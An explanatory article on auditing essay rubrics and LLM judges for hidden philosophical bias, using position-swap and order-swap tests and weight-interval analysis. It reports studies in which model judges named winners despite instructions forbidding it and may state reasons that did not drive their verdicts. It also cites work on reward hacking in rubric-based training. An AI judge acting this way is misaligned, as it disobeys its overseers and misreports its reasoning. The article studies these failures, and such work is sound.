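# Auditing grading rubrics for hidden philosophical commitments through position-swap tests

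## How a grading rubric can take sides

A grading rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a text. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to grade answers that can't be checked against an answer key, such as medical advice or moral reasoning. The grader in these cases is often a language model too, and its grades may be used to train another model.

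Philosophical writing is awkward to grade with a rubric because informed people still disagree on many of its questions, and a good essay may defend either side. A grader can follow a rubric faithfully and still give one side more marks than the other, on grounds that the losing side would never accept. This can happen without anyone intending it. Auditing a rubric means finding out whether it has that effect and which of its lines produces it.

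### From rubric to score

Each criterion in a rubric is an item. The judge is the person or language model that applies the rubric. For a model judge, the rubric is only part of the judge prompt, the full instruction it receives. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes the simplest form of judge prompt, which contains an instruction that sets the grading task, a scale with a description of every possible score, and slots for the question and the answer. One of the study's judge prompts also contains a reference answer that would earn the highest mark. On a disputed question, a reference answer that argues for one side could bias the grading towards that side before the judge reaches the rubric.

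Some rubrics lead to one overall score and others to a separate score for each item. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call these holistic and analytic rubrics. The school-essay rubric that Dev and colleagues used is holistic. Its top score of 6 goes to an essay that "effectively and insightfully develops a point of view" and shows "outstanding critical thinking", with no hint of which point of view that should be. With an analytic rubric the judge returns a yes or no, or a mark on a short scale, for every item, and a formula combines the marks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the common one:

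score = (weight of item 1 × mark on item 1 + … + weight of item k × mark on item k) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the size of the weight to the score when the fault is absent.

The closest large example to a philosophy rubric is an ethics benchmark, *MoReBench* (2025), which contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 rubric items, with weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model judge decides whether a response meets each item. The weighted total is the score for that dilemma, and people compare models by their average score over all the dilemmas.

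The same score can also serve as a training reward. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge scored each answer against the rubric, and the training algorithm made higher-scoring answers more likely. Those experiments covered medicine and science, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. If answers on one side of an open philosophical question reliably score higher, the same procedure should make the model take that side more often.

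### What counts as a philosophical commitment

A rubric has a philosophical commitment when its scoring depends on assuming a claim that informed philosophers dispute.

Many rubric items do not take sides, because the claims they rely on are not in dispute among philosophers. Nearly all philosophers accept that an argument should be valid, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and that a reader should be able to tell what the author is claiming. A penalty for an invalid argument applies equally to an author and her opponents. The boundary is somewhat unclear, since logicians disagree about which forms of inference are valid, and philosophers disagree about how much clarity a hard subject allows. One way to test an item is to ask whether a competent defender of each side would accept it as a fair reason to mark down her own essay.

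The other condition, that the marks depend on the claim, matters just as much. An item that gives credit for explaining a theory correctly does not presuppose that the theory is true. Even when a rubric does rest on a theory, the problem arises only if that commitment is undeclared. In a companion set of 150 cases, the *MoReBench* experts wrote items strictly within one of five named ethical theories, so readers know what the scores assume. These theories include Kantian deontology, which grounds morality in duties, and Benthamite act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total good it produces.

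Rubric designers try to stay neutral. The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote items from the task instruction alone, without seeing any candidate answers, so that each item would remain a "neutral, instruction-aligned constraint". This stops annotators from tailoring items to an answer they like, but the views on ethics or method they already held can still shape what they write. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values that AI agents act on, pairs two values for each task and scores both on the same three-level scale, to avoid "an implicit moral baseline". This works well for measuring which way an agent leans. An essay rubric, however, has to rank some essays above others, so using the same scale for both sides can't ensure that it treats them evenly, and its evenness has to be tested.

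### An example: may a doctor lie?

Suppose a judge is marking two essays on whether a doctor may lie to a patient to spare the patient distress. In essay A, the author answers no, because doctors have a duty to tell patients the truth even when a lie would have good effects. In essay B, the author answers yes, when the lie would do more good than the truth. The essays are equally well written and argued, and the judge marks each from 0 to 4 on six items. The essays, the rubric and the marks below are invented for illustration.

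| Item | What earns the marks |
|---|---|
| R1 | States a clear thesis |
| R2 | Identifies everyone affected and weighs harms and benefits to them |
| R3 | Answers the strongest objection |
| R4 | Reaches a balanced conclusion giving weight to both sides |
| R5 | Supports claims with evidence |
| R6 | Tests its principle against intuitions about cases |

All six items look like ordinary good advice to a student. R1 is about as safe as an item can be, but R2, R4 and R6 are more doubtful.

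R2 may presuppose that harms and benefits bear on the answer. Essay B treats them as the whole answer, so the item describes its method. Essay A can list the people affected, including later patients who need to be able to trust their doctors. But if its writer holds that the duty to be honest binds whatever the consequences, she must either do a weighing she thinks irrelevant or lose marks. Many other defenders of honesty would do the weighing willingly, because they regard honesty as a weighty reason that a great enough harm can override. R2 therefore presupposes much less than utilitarianism, but it still counts against anyone who thinks that some duties are absolute.

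Published ethics rubrics contain similar items. About 39% of the *MoReBench* items concern identifying the relevant moral considerations. This wording is broader than R2's because considerations can include duties as well as harms. Another 24% concern how a response integrates those considerations, which *MoReBench* describes as making "reasonable trade-offs between conflicting moral priorities". An author who denies that honesty can be traded off against other priorities would struggle to earn some of those marks.

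R4 has two readings. If the marks are for presenting the opposing case fairly, almost any philosopher would accept the item. If the conclusion itself must give weight to both sides, R4 presupposes that both sides have weight, and a firm verdict loses marks however good the argument for it. This penalises both the absolutist about honesty and the strict utilitarian, for whom honesty matters only through its effects. Essays A and B might then lose equal marks, while a third essay that ends in a compromise scores higher. Rubric writers do not even agree that compromise is a merit. *MoReBench* criticises two Claude models for recommending a "nuanced compromise" where concrete steps would have been more helpful.

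R6 may presuppose that intuitions about cases are evidence. An intuition here is the immediate judgement that a lie would be wrong, or harmless, in a particular imagined situation. Many moral philosophers test principles against such judgements. Others suspect that intuitions mostly reflect upbringing or emotion, and would keep a well-supported principle even where it feels wrong. Utilitarians have often had reason to take this view, because their theory has implications that many people find repugnant. Essay B is therefore more likely than essay A to lose marks under R6, while the opposite is true of R2. R6 also assumes that the author has a principle to test, and philosophers who think moral judgement works without principles would reject that assumption.

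### Where a commitment can sit

The examples so far all concern the wording of an item, which can change scores substantially. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined *MoReBench*. By their count, 44% of the human-written rubrics failed the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and rewriting them to meet it raised model scores by 18.4 points on average. That result concerns overall scores in ethics, so it does not show that the old wording favoured one side of any dispute. Rewriting a rubric can also add requirements unintentionally. When Dev and colleagues had a language model refine their school-essay rubric, the new top level for argument required an essay that "anticipates counter-arguments", which the original rubric does not mention. Most philosophers would welcome the addition, but the model's task was to make the rubric clearer and more consistent.

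The rule for combining item scores can also contain a philosophical commitment. Suppose essay A gets 1 on R2 and 3 on everything else, while essay B gets 1 on R6 and 3 on everything else. With equal weights, both essays total 16 out of 24, and the rubric looks even. If the weight of R2 is tripled, essay A falls to 18 out of 32, or 56%, and essay B rises to 22 out of 32, or 69%. Without changing the wording of any item, the person who chose the weights has applied the philosophical opinion that failing to weigh harms is a worse fault than ignoring intuitions.

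Rules other than a weighted sum can be harsher. The rewritten school-essay rubric caps the score at 3 out of 6 for an essay that breaks down badly on one dimension, even if it is perfect on the other four. If R2 had a cap like that, the absolutist about honesty could not do well, however good the rest of her essay was. Some rubrics don't state how to trade off one item against another, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges then pick a winner anyway. Gunjal and colleagues found that giving the judge all the items and asking for one overall rating worked better than their fixed weighted sum. But this method has no formula to inspect, so an auditor cannot tell how much R2 counted.

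Finally, the judge's own reading can favor one side. R5 gives marks for evidence. A judge that takes evidence to mean data will find more of it in essay B, which relies on predictions about distress and recovery, than in essay A, which argues from doctors' duties. R3 leaves the judge to decide which objection is strongest, and that decision depends partly on which theory the judge already finds plausible. A judge may also give higher marks to conclusions that match its own usual answers, whatever the rubric contains.

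Some evidence suggests that judges differ most on the items that leave them most to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports on AI research questions against the same 931 items. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of decisions about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and report that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the resulting scores. Neither study used philosophical essays, but both suggest that an audit result applies to a rubric as used by a particular judge, and that a rubric that seems even-handed with one model needs to be checked again with another.

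### The position-swap test and the order swap

The most direct way to look for a commitment is to grade essays like A and B and compare the results. A position-swap test does this with matched essays, which are pairs made as equal as possible in everything but the position each defends and the reasons it gives. The position gap is the average difference in grade between the two sides. *MoReBench* includes a small position-swap test. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the scores of the two sides did not differ significantly, though a sample of that size could miss a modest gap.

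In the literature on model judges, "position" usually refers instead to where a text appears in the prompt. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. The standard remedy is an order swap, in which the judge sees the same two texts again in reverse order. Soumik (2026) calls this a "Position Swap" in *Judging the Judges*, which is a different paper from the one by Liu and colleagues with the same main title. He keeps the verdict if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. To measure the bias, he showed five judges pairs of identical answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for either slot, the bias was never larger than 0.04. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses "position" for the place of a score option in a rubric's list, and reports that the order of the options can affect which score a judge picks.

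Passing an order swap is not evidence that the grading is neutral between conclusions. A judge that picks essay B in either order passes, but it may pick B only because of R2. When a judge grades one essay at a time, there is no order to reverse, yet the position gap can be just as large. An auditor who shows matched essays side by side needs the order swap to remove the effect of placement and the position-swap test to measure what remains.

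Grading matched essays is one of several ways to audit a rubric. An auditor can also analyse the rubric's text and weights, or check whether the best essay from each school of thought could earn the marks for each item. She can ask philosophers who disagree to review the rubric, or change a single item and see how the grades change. Few published studies have done any of these with philosophy rubrics, so much of the evidence comes from ethics, politics and general essay grading.

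## What the text and weights of a rubric settle

Even before anyone grades an essay with a rubric, the wording of each item shows what it presupposes, and the weights show which faults can keep an essay from winning. An auditor cannot tell from the wording or the weights what marks a judge will give.

### Reading an item

To check a rubric item for hidden commitments, the auditor writes down what must be true for the item to measure an essay's quality. This is usually the claim that an essay on the question is better for having a certain feature. She then asks who denies the claim and whether they could still earn the marks without pretending to agree.

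In the lying doctor example, a judge could read "evidence" in rubric item R5 narrowly, as data, or broadly, as any good reason. On the narrow reading, R5 tracks quality only if findings about how patients react to bad news bear on whether the doctor may lie. A Kantian who grounds honesty in what people owe one another as rational agents denies that they do. She could cite a few studies to earn the marks, but she wouldn't think they improved her argument. On the broad reading, R5 tracks quality only if good reasons bear on whether the doctor may lie, which hardly anyone denies. The auditor should therefore record a commitment only under the narrow reading.

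R3 is harder to fault because nearly all philosophers agree that an essay should answer the strongest objection to it, even if they disagree about which objection is strongest. For essay A, a utilitarian might choose the objection that the truth will cause suffering, while a Kantian might choose the objection that doctors also have a duty to protect their patients.

Ludwig Wittgenstein held in his later work that philosophy should not advance theses, so an essay written in that spirit would lose marks even under R1, which demands a clear thesis. One dissenter can't be enough reason to reject an item, or every rubric would have to be rejected. It matters more whether people who deny an item's underlying claim are likely to have their essays graded on this rubric, and how many marks they could lose. Kantians will certainly write about lying to patients, so R5 deserves more attention than R1.

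This procedure takes little effort, but it depends on what the auditor knows. If she has never come across a philosopher who rejects an assumption, she may not recognize it as one.

### Terms with more than one reading

R5 caused trouble because "evidence" has two legitimate senses, and a judge has to pick one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest its meaning. The paper distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague. "Evidence" in R5 is both, since a judge who decides that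 it means data must still decide how much data is enough.

Vague terms in a rubric tend to make grades erratic, though a judge can also apply them more strictly to one side. An ambiguous term can raise or lower the grades of a whole class of essays together, because one meaning may suit a school of thought that another meaning excludes. The auditor should list the meanings of an ambiguous term and apply the reading procedure to each.

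Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the phrase "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and presents the result as neutral. In one of their examples, a manager asks a model for the most qualified candidate. "Qualified" might mean productive, good with colleagues or able to lead, but the model may return a single name as if there were one correct answer. A mark of 2 out of 4 for evidence could hide the same kind of choice.

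Giving the rubric to several judges and looking for disagreement may not catch these choices. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of judge models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to guide its models. The judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios when applying the principle about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as inconsistency and want to remove it by tightening the rules or the way models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions, and that unanimity would be more worrying because it would suggest that only one reading existed.

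In an audit, disagreement between judges is a good reason to reread an item, but agreement does not rule out a hidden commitment, since five judges might all take "evidence" to mean data. The paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is conceptual and does not measure how often any of this happens. They also accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. Much of the problem disappears if the rubric's author writes the intended reading into the item, because critics can then see what they are objecting to.

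### What the list leaves out

A rubric can also favour one side by omitting items. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any list of criteria for a complex piece of work is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from such lists. Some work will therefore have important merits that the chosen criteria miss.

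The example rubric has a gap of this kind. R2 gives marks for weighing harms and benefits, the main focus of essay B, but no item gives marks for explaining what a doctor owes a patient, the main focus of essay A. The best pages of essay A would therefore earn no marks directly, even though the rubric contains nothing against duties.

Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is adequate. The assessor should be unable to find or construct an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on all the criteria, or a mediocre one that is strong on all of them. He had biased coverage in general in mind, but the test is easy to adapt to philosophical bias. If the outstanding essays that score badly mostly defend one conclusion, the rubric's omissions favour the other.

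His larger claim is that fixed criteria and a formula for combining them cannot always produce the right grade for complex work. He calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from a lack of clarity, which more information could fix. His evidence comes from conversations with university teachers across many disciplines. They reported, for example, that a piece they judged brilliant overall sometimes did not earn top marks on every criterion. These reports show that grading by criteria and grading by overall impression can give different results, but not that the overall impression was correct, since there is no independent measure of an essay's quality to check either against.

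### Testing whether the weights decide the winner

Pan and colleagues give a formal test for whether a rubric supports any winner. Suppose a judge gives essays A and B the following marks out of 4, which differ from those in the earlier example.

| Item | Essay A | Essay B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Clear thesis | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R2 Weighs harms and benefits | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| R3 Strongest objection | 4 | 3 | +1 |
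| R4 Balanced conclusion | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R5 Evidence | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| R6 Intuitions about cases | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | −1 |

With equal weights, B wins by 18 to 17. Halving the weight of R2 takes half a mark from A and two marks from B, so A wins by 16.5 to 16. The essays tie when R2 counts for two-thirds as much as each other item. Anyone who thinks weighing consequences matters less than that should prefer A, and anyone who thinks it matters more should prefer B, even if they agree on every mark in the table.

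The test generalises this calculation. The last column of the table is a list of differences, x = (0, −3, +1, 0, −1, +2). A weighting w gives each item a share of the total, with no share below zero and all the shares adding up to 1. W is the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. For any one of them, the difference between the essays is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The auditor finds the lowest and highest values that w·x takes as w ranges over W. If both are above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if both are below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner, and anyone who names one is relying on a premise that is not in the rubric.

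When a rubric gives no weights, W contains every possible weighting. The value then ranges from −3, with all the weight on R2, to +2, with all the weight on R6. This interval includes zero, so the rubric supports neither essay.

Requiring every item to have at least 10% of the weight rules out the unrealistic case in which one item has all of it. This narrows the interval to between −1.3 and +0.7, which still leaves both results possible. B becomes the supported winner only when every item is guaranteed more than about 15.4% of the weight, close to the 16.7% each would have if the weights were equal.

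A rubric's author could instead declare an order of importance. If R2 must count at least as much as any other item, the interval runs from −3 to 0. No permitted weighting lets A win, but some produce a tie, for example when R2, R3 and R6 share all the weight equally, so B is still not a supported winner under the strict rule of Pan and colleagues.

If one essay scores higher than another on at least one item and lower on none, it wins under any weighting that gives every item positive weight. This is called dominance. The losing essay's author can still object to the items or the marks, but not to the weights.

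Pan and colleagues also measured the effect of adding an explicit trade-off. They used 30,425 chatbot comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset, in which people judged two systems on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. Dominance settled 78% of the comparisons. Adding the fairly mild premise that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 756. These new verdicts contradicted the rater's own overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the verdicts based on dominance. Because the premise was stated openly, anyone could see which verdicts depended on it.

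### When adding up is itself in dispute

The interval test assumes that marks should be combined by some weighted sum. Sadler calls addition "essentially a device of convenience" and describes other rules that assessors may follow without realising it. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum level on every criterion, while a disjunctive rule lets a high level on one criterion earn the grade.

Applied to the marks in the table, a rule that demands at least 2 on every item fails essay A because of R2 and passes essay B. A rule that gives the top grade to any essay with full marks for answering the strongest objection rewards A but not B. The two rules favour different essays, and neither uses weights. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover vetoes, strict priorities or interactions, where the value of one merit depends on the presence of another. By Sadler's count, six criteria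 allow 15 interactions between pairs alone.

Sadler also points out that adding marks assumes every step on a scale is worth the same. In the table, B's lead on R2 counts three times as much as A's lead on R3 only because the judge's scale has three steps between 1 and 4. If the step from 1 to 2 marks the difference between ignoring harms and mentioning them, and the next two steps reward only extra detail, the lead of three overstates B's advantage. An auditor can read the descriptions of the levels and judge whether the steps look equal, but she can't settle the question by arithmetic.

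### What judges do when no rule is stated

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without stating the premise its verdict depends on. The term describes the verdict, not the model's intentions or inner workings. They built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to measure how often this happens.

The tasks are small exercises in arithmetic, number comparison and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly identify 66 as larger than 11. One includes all the required working but exceeds the word limit, while the other is short but omits part of the working. The rubric has no rule for whether completeness matters more than brevity. Of the 4,200 pairs in the main experiment, 1,345 contain such a conflict. In the rest,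 either the two answers are equal on every criterion, or one is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other.

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues gave the judges a list showing which answer was ahead on each criterion, if either, so the judges did not have to read any answers. The prompt instructed them to declare every conflict between criteria undetermined and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. Six freely downloadable models, running without a step-by-step reasoning mode, made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict. On the pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

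Most of these verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Across all the models, 577 verdicts favored the same answer in both orders, and all of them favored the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had explicitly forbidden deciding that way.

Reasoning almost eliminated unsupported verdicts when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible pattern of five criteria and gave only 2 such verdicts in 9,720 judgements of conflicts. This suggests that capable judges can apply a trade-off rule when the prompt contains one.

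Most rubrics contain no such rule. Pan and colleagues therefore had a frontier reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, read the answers themselves in 200 conflicting pairs, each shown in both orders, making 400 cases. With the explicit rule, the model named no winner in any case. Without the rule, it could explain its verdict or call the result undetermined, and it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of the 400, it did not state the premise its verdict needed.

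GPT-6.1-sol also tended to favor the answer that was ahead on more criteria. It named a winner in 8 of 148 cases when each answer was ahead on one criterion, and in 103 of 156 when the split was two to one. Counting criteria weights them equally, which is defensible, but the rubric did not specify equal weights.

If judges of philosophical essays also count items, their verdicts would depend on how the rubric's author divides up her criteria. In the invented table, A leads on R3 and R6 while B leads on R2 and R5, so they tie two to two. Splitting R2 into one item for identifying the people affected and another for weighing the harms could put B ahead three to two, even though the author's view of what is important hasn't changed. We can't use TradeoffBench's percentages to estimate how often this would happen with essays, because its tasks are not philosophical and its criteria are mechanical.

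Reasoning judges showed a different weakness on more open-ended material, where they often missed conflicts between criteria that human raters had agreed on. In MultiPref, a collection of human judgements about chatbot answers, Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs where four raters agreed that each answer was better on at least one of three criteria: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The judges had to assess the criteria themselves and declare any conflict undetermined. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable responses, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. None of these verdicts broke the rule, because the judge's own assessments showed one answer dominating.

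The same could happen with essays A and B. A judge that finds B's position more plausible might mark A down on objections and intuitions until no conflict is left. B would then appear to win under any weighting, and the interval test would not detect a problem. Human graders can do the same deliberately. Some teachers Sadler describes adjusted their marks on individual criteria until the total matched the grade they already believed was right.

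### Whether a holistic judge needs declared weights

A natural response is to drop the weights and have a judge give one overall grade, as experienced examiners often do. Overall ratings beat the weighted sum in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

Sadler makes the best case for this view. Experts notice merits that nobody thought to list, and they see how the parts of a work support or undermine one another. Applying fixed weights to every essay loses some of that information. On this account, a good examiner who must declare weights has to misdescribe how she grades.

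He says that indeterminacy alone does not justify holistic grading, and he lists that method's known faults. Examiners become more lenient or more severe over a long session, and their grade for one piece of work can depend on the quality of the work they read just before it. He adds that the smaller judgements in criterion-by-criterion grading probably share many of these faults.

A judge can reach a good verdict without declaring any weights, as the reply says. But the judge still has to decide between an essay that is better on duties and one that is better on consequences, and that decision can contain a philosophical commitment even if nobody writes it down. Pan and colleagues asked the same six models which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed. On 849 of the conflicts, the models named a winner between 96.6% and 100% of the time. This suggests that an ordinary request for an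 overall judgement rarely leaves a conflict undecided. It is not evidence of disobedience, because these models had no rule to break.

In a parallel experiment on the same kinds of task, reversing the order of the two answers changed between 22% and 65% of verdicts, depending on the model, even after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. No theory of expert judgement holds that an answer is better because it appears first, so this result makes it hard to believe that the verdicts described above reflected sensible case-by-case judgement, as a defender of holistic grading could argue. Between 13% and 32% of the choices also could not be reconciled with any single set of weights. This is not damaging alone, since Sadler's expert would not follow a single set of weights either, and some of the misfit may come from the order effect. Essays give a judge far more to consider than these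 exercises do, so a model might be more or less consistent when grading them.

Asking a holistic judge to state its reasons helps somewhat. When GPT-6.1-sol judged the open-ended MultiPref answers with no rule for trade-offs, it stated a premise in 29 of the 36 verdicts where its own assessments conflicted. In the arithmetic tasks it did so in only 52 of 176. An auditor can read a stated premise, such as "the harm to the patient outweighs the breach of trust", like a rubric item, by asking what it assumes and who denies it. But Pan and colleagues classified only what the model wrote in its final answers, and a judge may give a reason that did not produce its verdict.

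## How to build and analyse a test with matched essays

A position-swap test shows what marks a judge gives to matched essays on opposite sides of a question. A model judge can grade the essays quickly and cheaply. It is harder to make the two sides equal and to work out how much of any difference in marks comes from the rubric.

### Choosing the questions

The test needs questions on which experts remain divided. If one side has a much stronger case, a competent judge should give it the higher grade. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 questions from existing collections to study models that argue with each other. One is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications she doesn't have, and another is whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Informed people disagree about the second question but hardly about the first,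 so only the second would suit a position-swap test. For a philosophical question, the auditor can check whether specialists have recently published defences of both answers.

The auditor also has to label the sides the same way across questions. Suppose she suspects a tilt towards utilitarianism but labels the sides "yes" and "no". A utilitarian might answer yes to "May a doctor lie?" and no to "Does a promise bind when breaking it would do slightly more good?" A rubric that favoured the utilitarian answer to both would produce gaps in opposite directions, which could average to zero. Labelling each side by the school that usually defends it avoids this. The auditor should write down the labels, and the size of gap that would matter to her, before she sees any grades.

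### Making the pairs

The easiest way to make a pair is to edit one essay as little as possible so that its conclusion reverses. This works well for bare claims. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, had models rate the persuasiveness of single sentences with and without the word "not", so the two versions differed in almost nothing but what they asserted. The method works less well for essays, because they also contain reasons. If the auditor only adds a "not" to the conclusion of essay A, the author argues that doctors must tell the truth at any cost and then concludes that they may lie, a contradiction that any competent judge would mark down. If the auditor changes the reasons as well, she has written a new essay instead of making a minimal edit.

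Using a language model to edit the essays introduces other differences. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They told a language model to flip one attribute of a text, such as the sentiment of a film review, and change nothing else. It also changed the tone, length and grammar, and nearly always corrected typos. One rewritten review was inconsistent, because the reviewer called the film the best ever but still said he gave it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness.

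Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice, first changing the attribute and then restoring it. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Both have passed through the model and lost their typos, so typos don't affect the comparison. They prove that this gives the right answer under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the change, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for philosophical essays, because a model may write more fluently for one conclusion than for the other.

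A second method is to write both essays from one outline, for example a thesis, a main reason, a test case, an objection, a reply and a conclusion, each with a word limit. This holds length and structure fixed, but not the strength of the reasons. The outline can also favour one side. If it includes a paragraph on expected effects, essay B's writer can put her best material there, while essay A's writer has to fill it with something she may think irrelevant. Building the outline from the rubric's own items is particularly unwise, because essay A would then contain the weighing of harms that R2 rewards, and the gap the auditor was looking for might disappear.

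The remaining method is to have adherents write independently, with a Kantian defending honesty and a utilitarian defending the lie, each as well as she can. Their essays contain the reasons each school actually values, so this is the most realistic test of how the rubric treats real opponents. But it leaves skill, style and polish uncontrolled. Using many writers on each side tends to average out individual differences, though not differences between the schools. If utilitarians tend to write in short numbered steps and the judge favours that format, essay B gains marks for its style. Adherents can also vet essays that other people wrote for their side, which makes the first two methods somewhat more realistic.

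No single method holds everything fixed except the position. A gap that appears both in essays written from a shared outline and in essays by adherents is more convincing than either result alone, because a quirk of the outline can't explain the gap in the adherents' essays.

### When the author believes one side

Auditors will often use a language model to write both essays in a pair, because this is cheap and seems to hold the author fixed. But if the model leans towards one of the two conclusions, only one essay will argue for the side it leans towards. The best evidence that this matters comes from Carro and colleagues' study of AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks a winner.

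Carro and colleagues first recorded the opinions of four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief and discarded every question on which any model changed its answer when the question was reworded. This left 145 questions, mostly everyday moral dilemmas. They concede that this is a fairly weak measure of belief, but a consistent answer is enough to show which way a model leans.

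The models then debated one another over three turns of about 200 words each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the main format, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing the other's, every model argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues used the wins to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They treated each model as two players, one arguing for its belief and the other against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

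The models won more debates when defending their beliefs, but a separate comparison favoured the arguments they wrote against those beliefs. GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without knowing which side the model believed. It preferred the arguments against the model's belief on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each).

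Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate text, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison with human psychology holds. The judge's own opinions could also explain the debate result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made 24 judgements of each question in the main format and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing it. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions, even without arguing better. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs, so they can't tell whether this or a real difference in persuasiveness explains the result.

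For a position-swap test, the conflict between the two results matters more than its explanation. If a model that leans utilitarian writes every pair, it always argues for its own view in the utilitarian essay and against it in the opposing one. This could widen or narrow the gap between the essays' scores, and the study gives no reliable way to predict which.

The auditor can remove much of the problem by using authors who lean in different directions and having each write both essays. Suppose, in an invented example, that authors who think the doctor may lie produce pairs in which essay B scores 2.6 points more than essay A on average. Authors who think he may not lie produce pairs in which essay B scores 1.0 point more. If believing a conclusion adds the same amount, b, to an essay's grade for both groups, and the true gap is g, then

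g + b = 2.6 and g − b = 1.0

so g is 1.8 and b is 0.8. The average of the two groups' gaps recovers g, and half their difference recovers b. The calculation fails if belief helps one group more than the other. It may also be hard to find models that lean towards the less popular answer, in which case the auditor needs human authors.

### Grading the essays

Before the judge grades the essays, the auditor removes any sign that they are paired and anything outside the argument that identifies an essay's author or school. The judge still sees each essay's conclusion, because that is what the test varies.

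The judge should first grade each essay alone, in a fresh conversation, so that the grade for one cannot depend on the other. Most rubrics are used this way, and the auditor calculates the position gap from these grades. The auditor can then show the judge both essays in each pair, once in each order, and ask which is better under the rubric. A direct comparison can reveal a preference that is too small to change a mark on a five-point scale.

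An order swap only works if neither essay answers the other. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before writing. The judge favoured the second debater by a wide margin in five of the six match-ups. Reversing the order of the text could not correct for this, because the replies would then have come before the arguments they answered. Each essay in a matched pair should therefore be written without access to the other.

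A model judge may give the same essay different marks on different runs, so the auditor repeats each grading several times and averages the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can help. If results vary between questions with variance V, the noise between runs has variance N, and the auditor uses n questions with K runs each, the variance of the average is

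(V + N/K) ÷ n

More runs reduce only the second term, whereas more questions reduce both. In Miller's example, where N is twice V, using two runs instead of one cuts the total variance by a third and using four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness in its output) just to remove the noise, because this can also change the average result.

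Grading an essay repeatedly does not make a model judge more accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges grade 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, with at least three runs per essay. One or two runs were enough to make a judge's grades reproducible, but those grades still tended to differ more from a trained human's than a second trained human's did. On a Portuguese exam marked out of 1,000, the strictest judge's average grade was 219 points below the most lenient judge's.

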